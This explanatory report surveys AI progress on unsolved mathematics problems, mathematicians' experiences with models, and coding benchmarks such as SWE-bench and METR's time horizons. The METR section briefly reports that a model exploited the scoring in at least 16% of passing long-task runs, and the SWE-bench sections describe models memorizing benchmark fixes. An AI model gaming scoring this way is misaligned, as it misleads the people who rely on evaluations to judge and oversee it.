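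This probably affects which problems a model solves as well as how many. Both of Astra's official solutions use elementary methods, which need little background that Lean's library lacks. That may reflect Astra's mathematical strengths, but the test would favour such solutions anyway. Open Problems doesn't have this bias, because a correct grid counts however the model found it, but it does favour questions whose answer is a concrete object.

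### OpenAI's 4,000 attempts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 covered far more problems than either benchmark. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the release contained 372 groups of results in 722 manuscripts, because a group could include a main theorem, supporting arguments and an alternative proof. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

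The success rate is about 9% if every group is counted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks the results down further. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions lowers the success rate to 6%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, or about 4% of everything the model attempted. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

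OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. Each group of results took about eleven attempts, which would have cost $1,100 to $11,000 if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. The upper end is close to the $10,000 per solution in Epoch AI's run, although OpenAI used a different model, accepted written proofs and chose its own problems.

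The average may also be a poor guide to the most impressive results. One 199-page paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, the first result of its kind. OpenAI said that this result didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues took to mean that it used much more than three hours of computing. The 372 groups aren't independent either. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release.

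The release is also a good check on a prediction that Dan Romik, a mathematician on the Open Problems editorial board, made in July. He expected at least one dramatic AI result within a year, but thought that AI breakthroughs would be fairly short and mostly counterexamples for at least that long. He was right about the dramatic result, but Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372, and the autumn's most important proofs were long. Romik had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem the benchmark could not include, because a program could check a disproof but not a proof. Less than five months later, Alpöge and Claude proved it.

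By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list (25%), and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had solved only five by September, with more than ten times the official run's budget. A stronger model probably helped more than the extra money had.

The 25% figure combines everyone's efforts at unknown cost, so it isn't any model's success rate. But Bloom chose the problems before anyone had solved them, and OpenAI had no say in the list, so the figure is much harder to dismiss as a selection of lucky successes. On 2 December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. A total like that rises with the number of attempts as well as with ability, whereas the number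 of problems on Bloom's list is fixed.

As solutions spread, the list will become less useful for testing new models. At the end of October, every model Epoch AI had tested had a training cutoff of June or earlier, before any of the solutions appeared. Models trained later may have been trained on the solutions, so Epoch AI plans to compare them only on conjectures that were still unsolved at their cutoff, which leaves 51 now that 17 have been solved.

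### What a list of open problems leaves out

Erdős mostly worked in number theory and combinatorics, and his problems tend to be easy to state. Bloom's selection also reflects his own preferences. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. One new idea could conceivably solve all seven, so they aren't independent tests. Open Problems also leans towards combinatorics and number theory, because these fields have many objects that a program can check. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* described answers to Erdős problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes as of August. A list from a field with longer definitions and less material in Lean might well have produced a lower rate than 25%.

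FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for partial progress. If a model proved that one of the conjectures implies a much more famous unsolved one, mathematicians might not expect anyone to get further on it for now, but the score would be zero. The October paper on the zeta function would have scored zero for the same reason on a list that contained the Riemann hypothesis.

A pass also doesn't show whether the method is new or useful elsewhere. Bloom recommended reading the solutions and experts' comments on them, as well as the scorecard, to find out whether AI can develop new techniques. By that standard, the Astra solution to watch is the one to problem 571, about how many lines a network can have without containing a given smaller one. Bloom considered it the hardest of the five and expected people to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

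Like the tests with known answers, both benchmarks start after someone has decided what to ask. For FrontierMath Erdős, a person who knew the field chose 68 of 652 questions and, where Erdős had been vague, picked the version that best captured the spirit of the problem. A model could therefore solve all 68 without making such choices itself.

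## What working mathematicians report from using AI

A model's success rate on unsolved problems is a poor guide to how much it helps mathematicians with everyday work, such as looking for a paper, working out an example or finding the mistake in an earlier argument. The main evidence about that kind of help comes from mathematicians' reports of their own use.

Mathematicians' reports of using AI are usually more informative than comments on a company's announcement, because someone who has asked a model a question knows how many attempts failed and how much help they gave. In October 2026, Science Media Center Germany published *KI in der Mathematik*, which contains statements by Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) about AlphaProof Nexus and other recent AI results. Johannes Schmitt, of ETH Zurich, isn't an expert in the areas where AlphaProof Nexus found proofs, and outsiders can't use the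 system, so he acknowledged that he could only describe how other mathematicians had reacted when discussing the value of its solutions.

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, published in August 2026, draws on interviews with over 20 mathematicians at the International Congress in Philadelphia in July. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future, and a fair number said AI had helped them in limited ways. Jacob Tsimerman, by contrast, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians do. He had just announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The job gives him a stake in AI's importance, though he may equally have taken it because he already held this view.

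### Searching the literature

Mathematicians most often told Understanding AI's reporter that they use AI to find techniques in unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face "a giant textbook for 500 pages" without knowing whether it would help. A model can now direct him to the results he needs.

Aaron Pixton writes in *Large Language Models in Math* (2025) that his work in algebraic geometry suggested every connected network should have a natural space of polynomials attached to it, with a dimension equal to the network's number of spanning trees. A spanning tree keeps just enough lines to join all the points, so a triangle has three, one for each line that can be dropped. Pixton didn't know what anyone called this space, so a keyword search would have worked badly. He described it to a model, and the papers it suggested included exactly what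 he wanted.

He didn't trust the model's summaries of those papers. A year later he still called reading such summaries "one of the most dangerous things you can do", because a summary can omit a condition the main theorem needs.

Many of AI's early "solutions" to Erdős problems also came from literature search. In 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT about problem 339, which looked too easy to still be open, and it gave him a reference to a published answer. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) recalls that because of cases like this, it was possible at first to laugh off such solutions.

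Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in January 2026 that he would be sceptical that the AI tools of the time raised productivity by more than a percent or two. In his view, finding papers was never the main bottleneck in research, and a tool that quickly finds "lemma 3.7" doesn't supply a good idea.

### Calculations and examples

Thomas Bloom had ChatGPT write the code for his Erdős problems website in 2023. At the time, according to Quanta Magazine, working with a model on the mathematics itself still seemed a distant possibility. Pixton found models most straightforwardly useful for writing code. He likes to work out concrete examples, and a model saves him from spending half an hour on a program he will use once. He can check the output against small cases he has already done by hand.

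Alonso Castillo-Ramirez told Understanding AI that ChatGPT had constructed a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by one fixed rule) with special properties he needed for his research. He thought the automaton would have been very hard to find even with a computer program, but it was only one part of a larger project.

Litt hoped that models would eventually do this kind of search on a large scale. Trying the obvious ideas for a construction takes him a few days, so he often doesn't look for one he is only idly curious about. A model could try the obvious ideas on thousands of such questions, while a person who wants a good idea typically has to "marinate" in one problem for months. In January 2026 he said that, at least in algebraic geometry, models asked to run such a search would fail essentially every time. OpenAI's release that October, drawn from about 4,000 attempted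 problems, came fairly close to what he had described, although it used an internal model that mathematicians couldn't try themselves.

### Lemmas and thesis problems

In late 2025 Timothy Gowers wrote on social media that he had needed a small result in the middle of a longer proof. GPT-5 proved it in about 20 seconds, using a lemma he hadn't heard of. He was confident he would have proved it himself in about an hour.

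Pixton's experience in August 2025 was much worse. A model gave him a proof with separate cases for odd and even whole numbers n, but the even case assumed that n/2 was odd, which is false for n = 4. He found such proofs tiring to check because an error could be in any line, whereas a human proof usually has a few obvious places where it might go wrong.

By May 2026 Gowers was reporting a considerably larger result, after giving ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers is the set of all sums of two members, including a member added to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} has five different sums and {0, 1, 3} has six. A set with k members has between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2 different sums, and every value in between is possible. Nathanson had shown that sets of numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 are enough to produce all these values, and asked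 whether a smaller range would do.

The model took 17 minutes to show that a range proportional to k² is enough. When k is 20, that replaces about a million with some multiple of 400. To get many totals, it helps to build the set partly from a Sidon set, whose pairs all have different sums. Nathanson's argument in effect used the powers of 2, which grow very fast. The model used one of the much more compact Sidon sets that mathematicians have long known.

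Gowers then asked about sums of h numbers instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had a method that needed a range growing exponentially with k. The model first made an improvement that Rajagopal considered routine. After two more prompts, it had reduced the range to a fixed power of k, using an approach that impressed Rajagopal much more.

His construction had used series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, whose twentieth term is about 275 billion. He used them because they produce a controlled number of coincidences between totals. For example, 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 equals 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, because each term is four times the one before. The model replaced this chain with separate pairs. It started with a compact set of numbers u₁, u₂, u₃, … that have no unwanted coincidences of their own, and added 4u₁, 4u₂, 4u₃, …. Each pair of uᵢ and 4uᵢ gives one relation of the right kind. That is about half as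 many relations as a chain of the same length gives, but the numbers no longer grow exponentially.

Rajagopal wrote that he would be very proud to have come up with such an idea after a week or two of thought, and that as far as he could tell it was completely original. He also judged the proof almost certainly correct. The bound it gives is loose. For sums of three numbers, his worked version allows a range of about k²⁷⁰, while the true answer could be as low as k³.

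The model spent about 40 minutes on the mathematics of this second problem and 80 minutes writing it up, by Gowers's timings. He contributed no mathematics and called the result "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", though not an amazing one, since it relied heavily on Rajagopal's work.

This creates a difficulty for supervisors, who often start new PhD students on an open question that nobody has tried very hard to answer. Gowers concluded that the question now also has to be too hard for a model. He noted that students can use models too, and that in his own collaborations models had been useful but had not produced game-changing ideas. He wasn't sure how far his conclusion applied beyond combinatorics, where research tends to start from a definite question. A gentle first problem is probably the part of research most like an olympiad, because somebody else has stated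 it clearly and it has a fair chance of having a manageable answer.

### Harder problems

In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) describes asking a model to prove a statement by an approach he had suggested, in a case where he cared about the answer. The model returned a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation he had missed, but the other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or wrong justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them before finding a better argument himself, and decided that he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

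Like Tao, he thinks the famous successes hide many failures. In his experience, models also have more trouble finding a good formula for something than proving or disproving a given statement. Contests and benchmarks mostly consist of questions with a definite answer or a definite claim to prove, so they may overstate how much a model would help someone like him.

Gowers (2026) describes a similar experience with a newer model in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August, days after OpenAI announced its ten results. One of those results answered a combinatorics question that he had worked on long before and hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. But in his own sessions with 5.6 Pro, approaches often sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. The model also often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which was encouraging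 until it had happened five times without obvious progress.

Gowers suspected that models lack a "nose" for which paths are worth following, and make up for it with wide knowledge and speed. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step offers ten plausible options, there are 10²⁰ paths, far too many to try. Someone who can rule out all but two options at each step has only about a million left. He therefore expected people to keep an advantage longest on problems that require long searches with many options at each step, though he thought models might acquire this judgement within a year or two.

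The October and November proofs don't show whether he was right, since either better judgement or a much larger search could have produced them. Part of the gap between his sessions and OpenAI's announcement may be because the ten results came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

### Checking, choosing questions and writing

Pixton changed his mind most about how useful models are for checking mathematics. In August 2025 he thought they were no use for finding mathematical errors in papers. A year later he called them good "sanity checkers" for his own half-formed ideas. He writes out a statement he doesn't fully understand and asks the model to look for a flaw in the setup, a counterexample or a standard proof. A serious reply can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask just before a break. Writing the question out carefully is often enough to answer it. But if the model replies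 with a long argument based on deep theorems, he has to check that argument, which may not be worth the time.

Neckrasov pays $200 a month for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and uses it for tasks such as reviewing drafts and filling gaps in proofs. He was the most intensive user Understanding AI met, but he still chooses each project's topic and the methods to try before asking for a proof.

First-hand reports of a model suggesting a good research question are much rarer. One mathematician told De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, that AI had found a link they hadn't noticed between their PhD thesis and another of their papers. Such a link could start a project. In October, Schmitt still listed generating good ideas and opening new lines of research among the things models weren't very good at, but he expected future models to manage both.

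Two of the 2026 Fields medallists disagreed about whether AI would remain weak at building theories. Yu Deng expected mathematicians to supply new theories while AI handled the technical details, and to keep revising which details counted as technical. When Understanding AI's reporter suggested to Tsimerman that AI might not be good at building theories, he replied that people had said that models that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that models that could solve contest problems would never do research. This is a fair criticism of treating a current weakness as permanent, but it doesn't show how long this one will last.

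Mathematicians have mixed opinions of models' writing. Pixton has had good results from writing a paragraph for each slide of a talk and letting a coding agent format everything. But like Tao, he finds models' mathematical explanations badly proportioned, and he adds that they are sometimes so condensed that they become wrong. Gowers thought the first version of the sumset proof rambled slightly, but the model turned it into a conventional-looking preprint in under two and a half minutes.

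### How assessments changed

In the summer of 2025, Vatter, in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, described "sharp peaks and valleys" in what models could do. Even the consumer versions could solve some problems that take people years of study to approach, and then stumbled on basic logic. Later reports contain plenty of unevenness too, but the peaks had moved a long way up:

| Date | Mathematician | Main field discussed | Model | Assessment |
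|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pixton | Algebraic geometry | Recent models, including GPT-5 | Helpful for code, search and formatting, but not proofs |
| January 2026 | Litt | Algebraic geometry and number theory | Leading models | A gain of a percent or two at most |
| May 2026 | Gowers | Combinatorics | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | A thesis chapter in under two hours |
| August 2026 | Pixton | Algebraic geometry | Not named | A gain of about 15% at most |
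| August 2026 | Gowers | Combinatorics | 5.6 Pro | Promising approaches that often fade |

Pixton's two documents offer the clearest comparison, because the same person assessed the same kinds of work a year apart. In between, the best AI result at the IMO rose from 35 points to 42, and AI disproved the unit distance conjecture. He used models much more in 2026, but they still hadn't been particularly useful for solving his own problems. A large rise in contest scores therefore went with only a modest gain in his research, though he warns that his experience is probably idiosyncratic.

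He says this is because progress depends mainly on his own understanding, which comes from time spent thinking. Working 15% faster saves about 13% of the time a project takes (1 − 1/1.15). If someone spends 13% of their time on code and literature search, a model that did both instantly would make them only about 15% faster.

Litt said in his January interview that the open problems AI had helped to solve by then were about as hard as easy or medium IMO problems, so a gold medal was "a pretty good baseline" for what to expect. This is unusually direct support for treating a medal as an indicator of research ability, but it applies only to the beginning of the year. In a February blog post on the First Proof challenge, he wrote that AI was very likely "bigger than the computer", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). He was judging the technology's importance,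 not re-estimating his own productivity, so this doesn't contradict the January figure. By August he had conceded his bet.

Most of the reactions in late November were to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which few people had helped to produce. For *Macht KI bald Mathematik ohne Menschen?*, Laura Schmitt (2026) interviewed three mathematicians at the University of Vienna, who agreed that their subject had changed permanently but was about more than solving problems. One, Nathanaël Berestycki, said mathematics had reached a tipping point. These reactions are evidence of how seriously experts took the result, but not of whether their own research had sped up.

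### Why testimony can mislead

Successes make better stories than failures, so published accounts can overstate how often a model succeeds. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians each try a model on one hard problem and it solves 50 of them. If half of those who succeed write about it, and only 1% of those who fail do, readers will see about 25 successes and 10 failures. The model will appear to succeed about 70% of the time when its real rate is 5%. Gowers wrote his May post because the result had surprised him, so it shows what the model could do at its best, not how often it does so. Pixton's documents are valuable partly because they include several days he wasted.

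Estimates of time saved are also guesses. Litt suspected that people were misreporting how much models helped them, since a new tool is fun to use and few people had tried to run rigorous tests. Enthusiasts may be the first to try a tool and the most willing to talk about it. But some mathematicians have reasons to play down what AI can do. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he is among those who fear for their jobs.

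Well-known professors are also heavily over-represented. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs because public discussion had mostly featured Fields medallists, AI companies and established academics, even though early-career researchers had the most at stake. A famous combinatorialist's view of which problems are gentle may be of limited use to a student in another field.

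Reports can also be out of date. Someone who tried a model in 2025, found an absurd error and never went back may still describe AI as it was then. Gowers stated the date of his August post for anyone reading it "a month from now", which he called the distant future.

### What authors disclose

Published papers offer a partial check on these reports, because they show what people did as well as what they thought. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv, the main online repository, that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% of all mathematics preprints, or about a quarter of those that acknowledged using AI, credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

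Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, did a smaller count by hand. He opened all 152 new preprints in classical analysis and representation theory from one week in September and sorted them by what their authors disclosed:

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 56% |
| No AI used | 6 | 4% |
| AI used only for language, formatting or figures | 8 | 5% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 35% |

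Of the 67 papers with a statement, 79% reported using AI for the mathematics. People who used AI have more reason to include a statement, so that figure is probably too high for papers in general. De Bie thought the 35% figure was probably too low. If every author who included no statement had used AI for the mathematics, the true share would be 91%, so the possible range is very wide.

The rapid rise between April and August can't confidently be attributed to greater use alone, because pressure to disclose was also growing. In June, ScienceBlogs (2026) reported on the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians called on researchers to disclose the tools they use. The Aperiodical reports that arXiv had also set a one-year ban for authors whose papers show clear evidence that they didn't check a model's output. The ban could encourage careful authors to disclose their AI use and others to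 hide it. After De Bie emailed them, several people promised to add a statement, so a missing statement is weak evidence that an author didn't use AI.

An acknowledgement also doesn't show that AI improved the paper or saved time. Schmitt said that submissions to arXiv had roughly doubled in two years, partly because of AI, and that arXiv had responded by limiting each person to two a month. Some of the extra papers are worthless. In September and October 2025, Litt counted 12 or 13 new papers in algebraic geometry that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and the style suggested that models had written them. He could once spot such a paper in ten seconds, but now needed several minutes.

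### Understanding, credit and publicity

Some of the strongest objections to AI in mathematics come from people who rate it highly. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a professor in Geneva and at the IHES near Paris, considers leading models far better than he is at many mathematical tasks. He says they can draw on his whole field, while he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. Yet in *Care for a little more AI?* (Duminil-Copin, 2026), he questions whether mathematicians need, or should welcome, a rapid spread of AI-generated proofs, though he accepts that problems with urgent applications are different.

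Terence Tao said in a public lecture at the July congress that mathematicians have several aims, such as solving problems, understanding the world and building a community, and that for a long time pursuing one served the others. A proof that nobody can explain puts these aims in conflict, because it solves a problem at the expense of understanding. *Understanding AI* cites William Thurston as a human precedent. Early in his career, he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but did not communicate the ideas behind them nearly as well. Other mathematicians left the area and it withered.

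Litt is more hopeful. He imagined a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them, and argued that mathematicians would rush in and start asking questions. The two views are compatible, because his library depends on guides that explain well, and Pixton found models weak at explaining. Juhász argues that people should preserve the ability to understand mathematics, but should not leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

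Mathematicians have also objected to how AI companies obtain and present results. Schmitt described protests that companies were using open questions as a testing ground and for publicity, and that badly written solutions might hold the subject back. He disagreed with the protesters because he regards mathematical questions as common property. After the announcement that AI had solved a special case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, some mathematicians feared that what they had typed into the companies' models during their own work on the equations had contributed to the solution. The companies denied this. If the fear were justified, the result would be weaker evidence of what the models could do alone. In its summary of the three experts' views, the Science Media Center advises researchers to consider the privacy of their data.

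In August, students at the California Institute of Technology obtained $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic, and a promise of the same amount from OpenAI, for a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI on open problems for 40 hours. An open letter objected that the companies would take credit for the students' work and that the event would produce a large amount of poor mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways. Tao and a Caltech professor brought the two sides together, and they settled on looking for new proofs of old results, such as one from 1963 that fills more than 250 pages. One of the organisers said that 2,000 mathematicians had signed the letter and as many people had applied to compete or judge.

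## How coding forecasts moved from contest ratings to repository tasks

Some early forecasts of AI coding ability relied on contest-style problems. For example, a long-running Metaculus question about when general AI will arrive requires a system to solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of problems from programming contests and practice sites. This is easy to check because a program can mark the answers. But OpenAI's early reasoning models showed that a much higher Codeforces rating could come with only a small improvement on multi-file projects.

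From 2024, forecasters increasingly used repository-level tasks, which take place inside an existing codebase, and then the length of task a model can complete. These indicators are closer to real software engineering than contest ratings are, but they are harder to score fairly. Models also soon neared the maximum score on several of them.

### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. Each task begins with an "issue", a user's written report of a problem, which the project has since fixed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure:

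1. The tester restores the repository, meaning the project's files, to its state just before the fix.
2. The model reads the issue and can search and edit the files. It sees neither the human fix nor the tests that will mark its work.
3. The model produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
4. The tester runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. If they now pass, the patch has solved the reported problem.
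5. The tester also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix. If any of them now fails, the patch has broken something else.

The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

One task comes from SymPy, an algebra library. Its function `kernS` turns text into a mathematical expression, and a user reported that it crashed on the text (2*x)/(x-1). According to the error message, the code used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. The model has to find the function, work out why this input skips the line that sets `kern`, and fix the code. The hidden test runs `kernS` on the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). The task requires no clever algorithm, and most of the work is reading someone else's code.

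### What the Verified subset fixed

The people who fixed these issues wrote the tests for their own use, and some tests check for behavior not described in the issue. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user pointed out that the program ignored a setting called `copy` and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to withdraw the setting. Their test requires a warning with the exact wording they agreed on in a later discussion, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

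OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 experienced developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task. One reviewer's serious objection was enough to remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61% for tests that might reject a correct solution. In total, the review eliminated 68% of the tasks. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing unfair tasks probably accounts for much of the gain.

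In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined the tasks left in the benchmark. By the reviewers' estimates, 39% of them would take an engineer who knew the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% less than an hour. The human fixes for the under-15-minute tasks changed five lines on average. The time estimates may be too low, since engineers who tried four of these tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. About 87% of the benchmark's tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

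The review made the marking fairer but the tasks less realistic, because it removed the vaguely described requests that working programmers often get. Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects, but not that they can design a system or add substantial features.

A score also depends heavily on the scaffold. Brand and Denain measured 33% for a version of DeepSeek's R1 model with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold.

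### From 33% to 93.9%

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64% in April 2025, 74.9% in August 2025 and 80.9% in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting results on the benchmark, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

One reason was that many tests were still faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, one task is to change a code-diagramming program so that it shows more information. The tests import a new function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails immediately.

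That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% after two people inspected 40 difficult tasks. If the 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 tasks, so it must have passed at least 52 of the 82. It may have inferred some unstated requirements from the surrounding code or memorized the fixes.

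OpenAI found direct evidence that models had memorized some of the tasks. It used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies in conversations of up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some fixes. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the issue and the exact change to a rule for checking usernames. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled which version of Django introduced a setting that the hidden tests required.

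OpenAI urged other developers to stop reporting the score too, but Anthropic still reported one in April. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". Brand and Denain's conclusion about small bug fixes probably still holds for the best models, but a difference between 81% and 94% may largely reflect how much of Django's history each model has memorized.

Training aimed at the benchmark is a separate problem, as it is with programming contests. In *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tested publicly available models that other developers had tuned for SWE-bench. It gave them three other kinds of task, such as repairing a damaged function, in Django, the project that supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified. Tuning that improved general skill with a codebase should have raised scores on these tasks. Scores fell more often than they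 rose, and no tuned model improved on all the other tests. The result shows that a SWE-bench score can rise without much wider improvement, but the models tested were much weaker than the leading ones, so it doesn't show that this explains the best models' scores.

### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierSWE

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are longer, include new features as well as fixes, and come from private as well as public repositories. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, whereas Verified had taken about a year and a half to go from 33% to 81%.

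OpenAI then audited Pro and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Broken tasks can make a Pro score too low, but they can also make it too high, because some have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. This is how a score of 80.3% is possible. OpenAI attributed the problems to where the tasks came from. Programmers had written the issues and tests for colleagues who could ask questions, and a test written to check one particular change is often bad at judging other solutions.

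Even a sound set of tests covers only part of what a project requires. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SwingArena* that real projects also run automatic checks on style and compatibility, and that contributors revise their patches after reviewers comment. In their benchmark, one model writes a patch and another writes a test to break it, much like a "hack" on Codeforces. The test counts only if the human fix passes it, so the second model can't win with an unreasonable test. It is harder still to determine whether maintainers would accept the patch.

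FrontierSWE's tasks differ most from short bug fixes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the September 2026 version has 34 tasks, and a model can work on each for up to 20 hours. One task is to rebuild git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in the programming language Zig. Others are to decode speech from recordings of brain activity and to train a model that forecasts the weather. Such projects often have no single right answer, so each attempt gets a score from 0 to 100% instead of a pass or fail. The headline figure is the average score across all tasks, with five attempts at each.

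Five attempts at each of 34 tasks could take 3,400 hours of agent time per model, and the result would still rest on only 34 tasks. An average of 50% could mean that a model half-finished every task or that it completed half of them and failed the rest, which would have very different consequences for an employer.

### METR's time horizon

A pass rate on one benchmark is hard to compare with a pass rate on another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures how long a task a model can complete, counted in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its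 successes and failures. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the human time, which is equivalent to

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two figures imply that b is about 0.81, so the curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task and a 39% chance on a four-hour one.

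The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and the model usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success varies even among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

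Horizons have grown very quickly. The first two figures below come from emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a summary of METR's original paper, and the last two come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The comparison is approximate because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
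| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The time horizon doubled roughly every seven months in METR's original analysis, which covered models from 2019 to 2025. For models since 2023, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the doubling time as 129 days.

The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Long tasks are also harder to mark. According to Metavert, METR reviewed the passing runs on tasks over eight hours and found that the model had exploited the scoring in at least 16% of them. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above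 16 hours were unreliable, so its tasks too had become too easy to measure the strongest models.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But the horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow.

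Equal multiples of the time people take to complete a task don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth before Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have required less improvement than METR's chart suggests.

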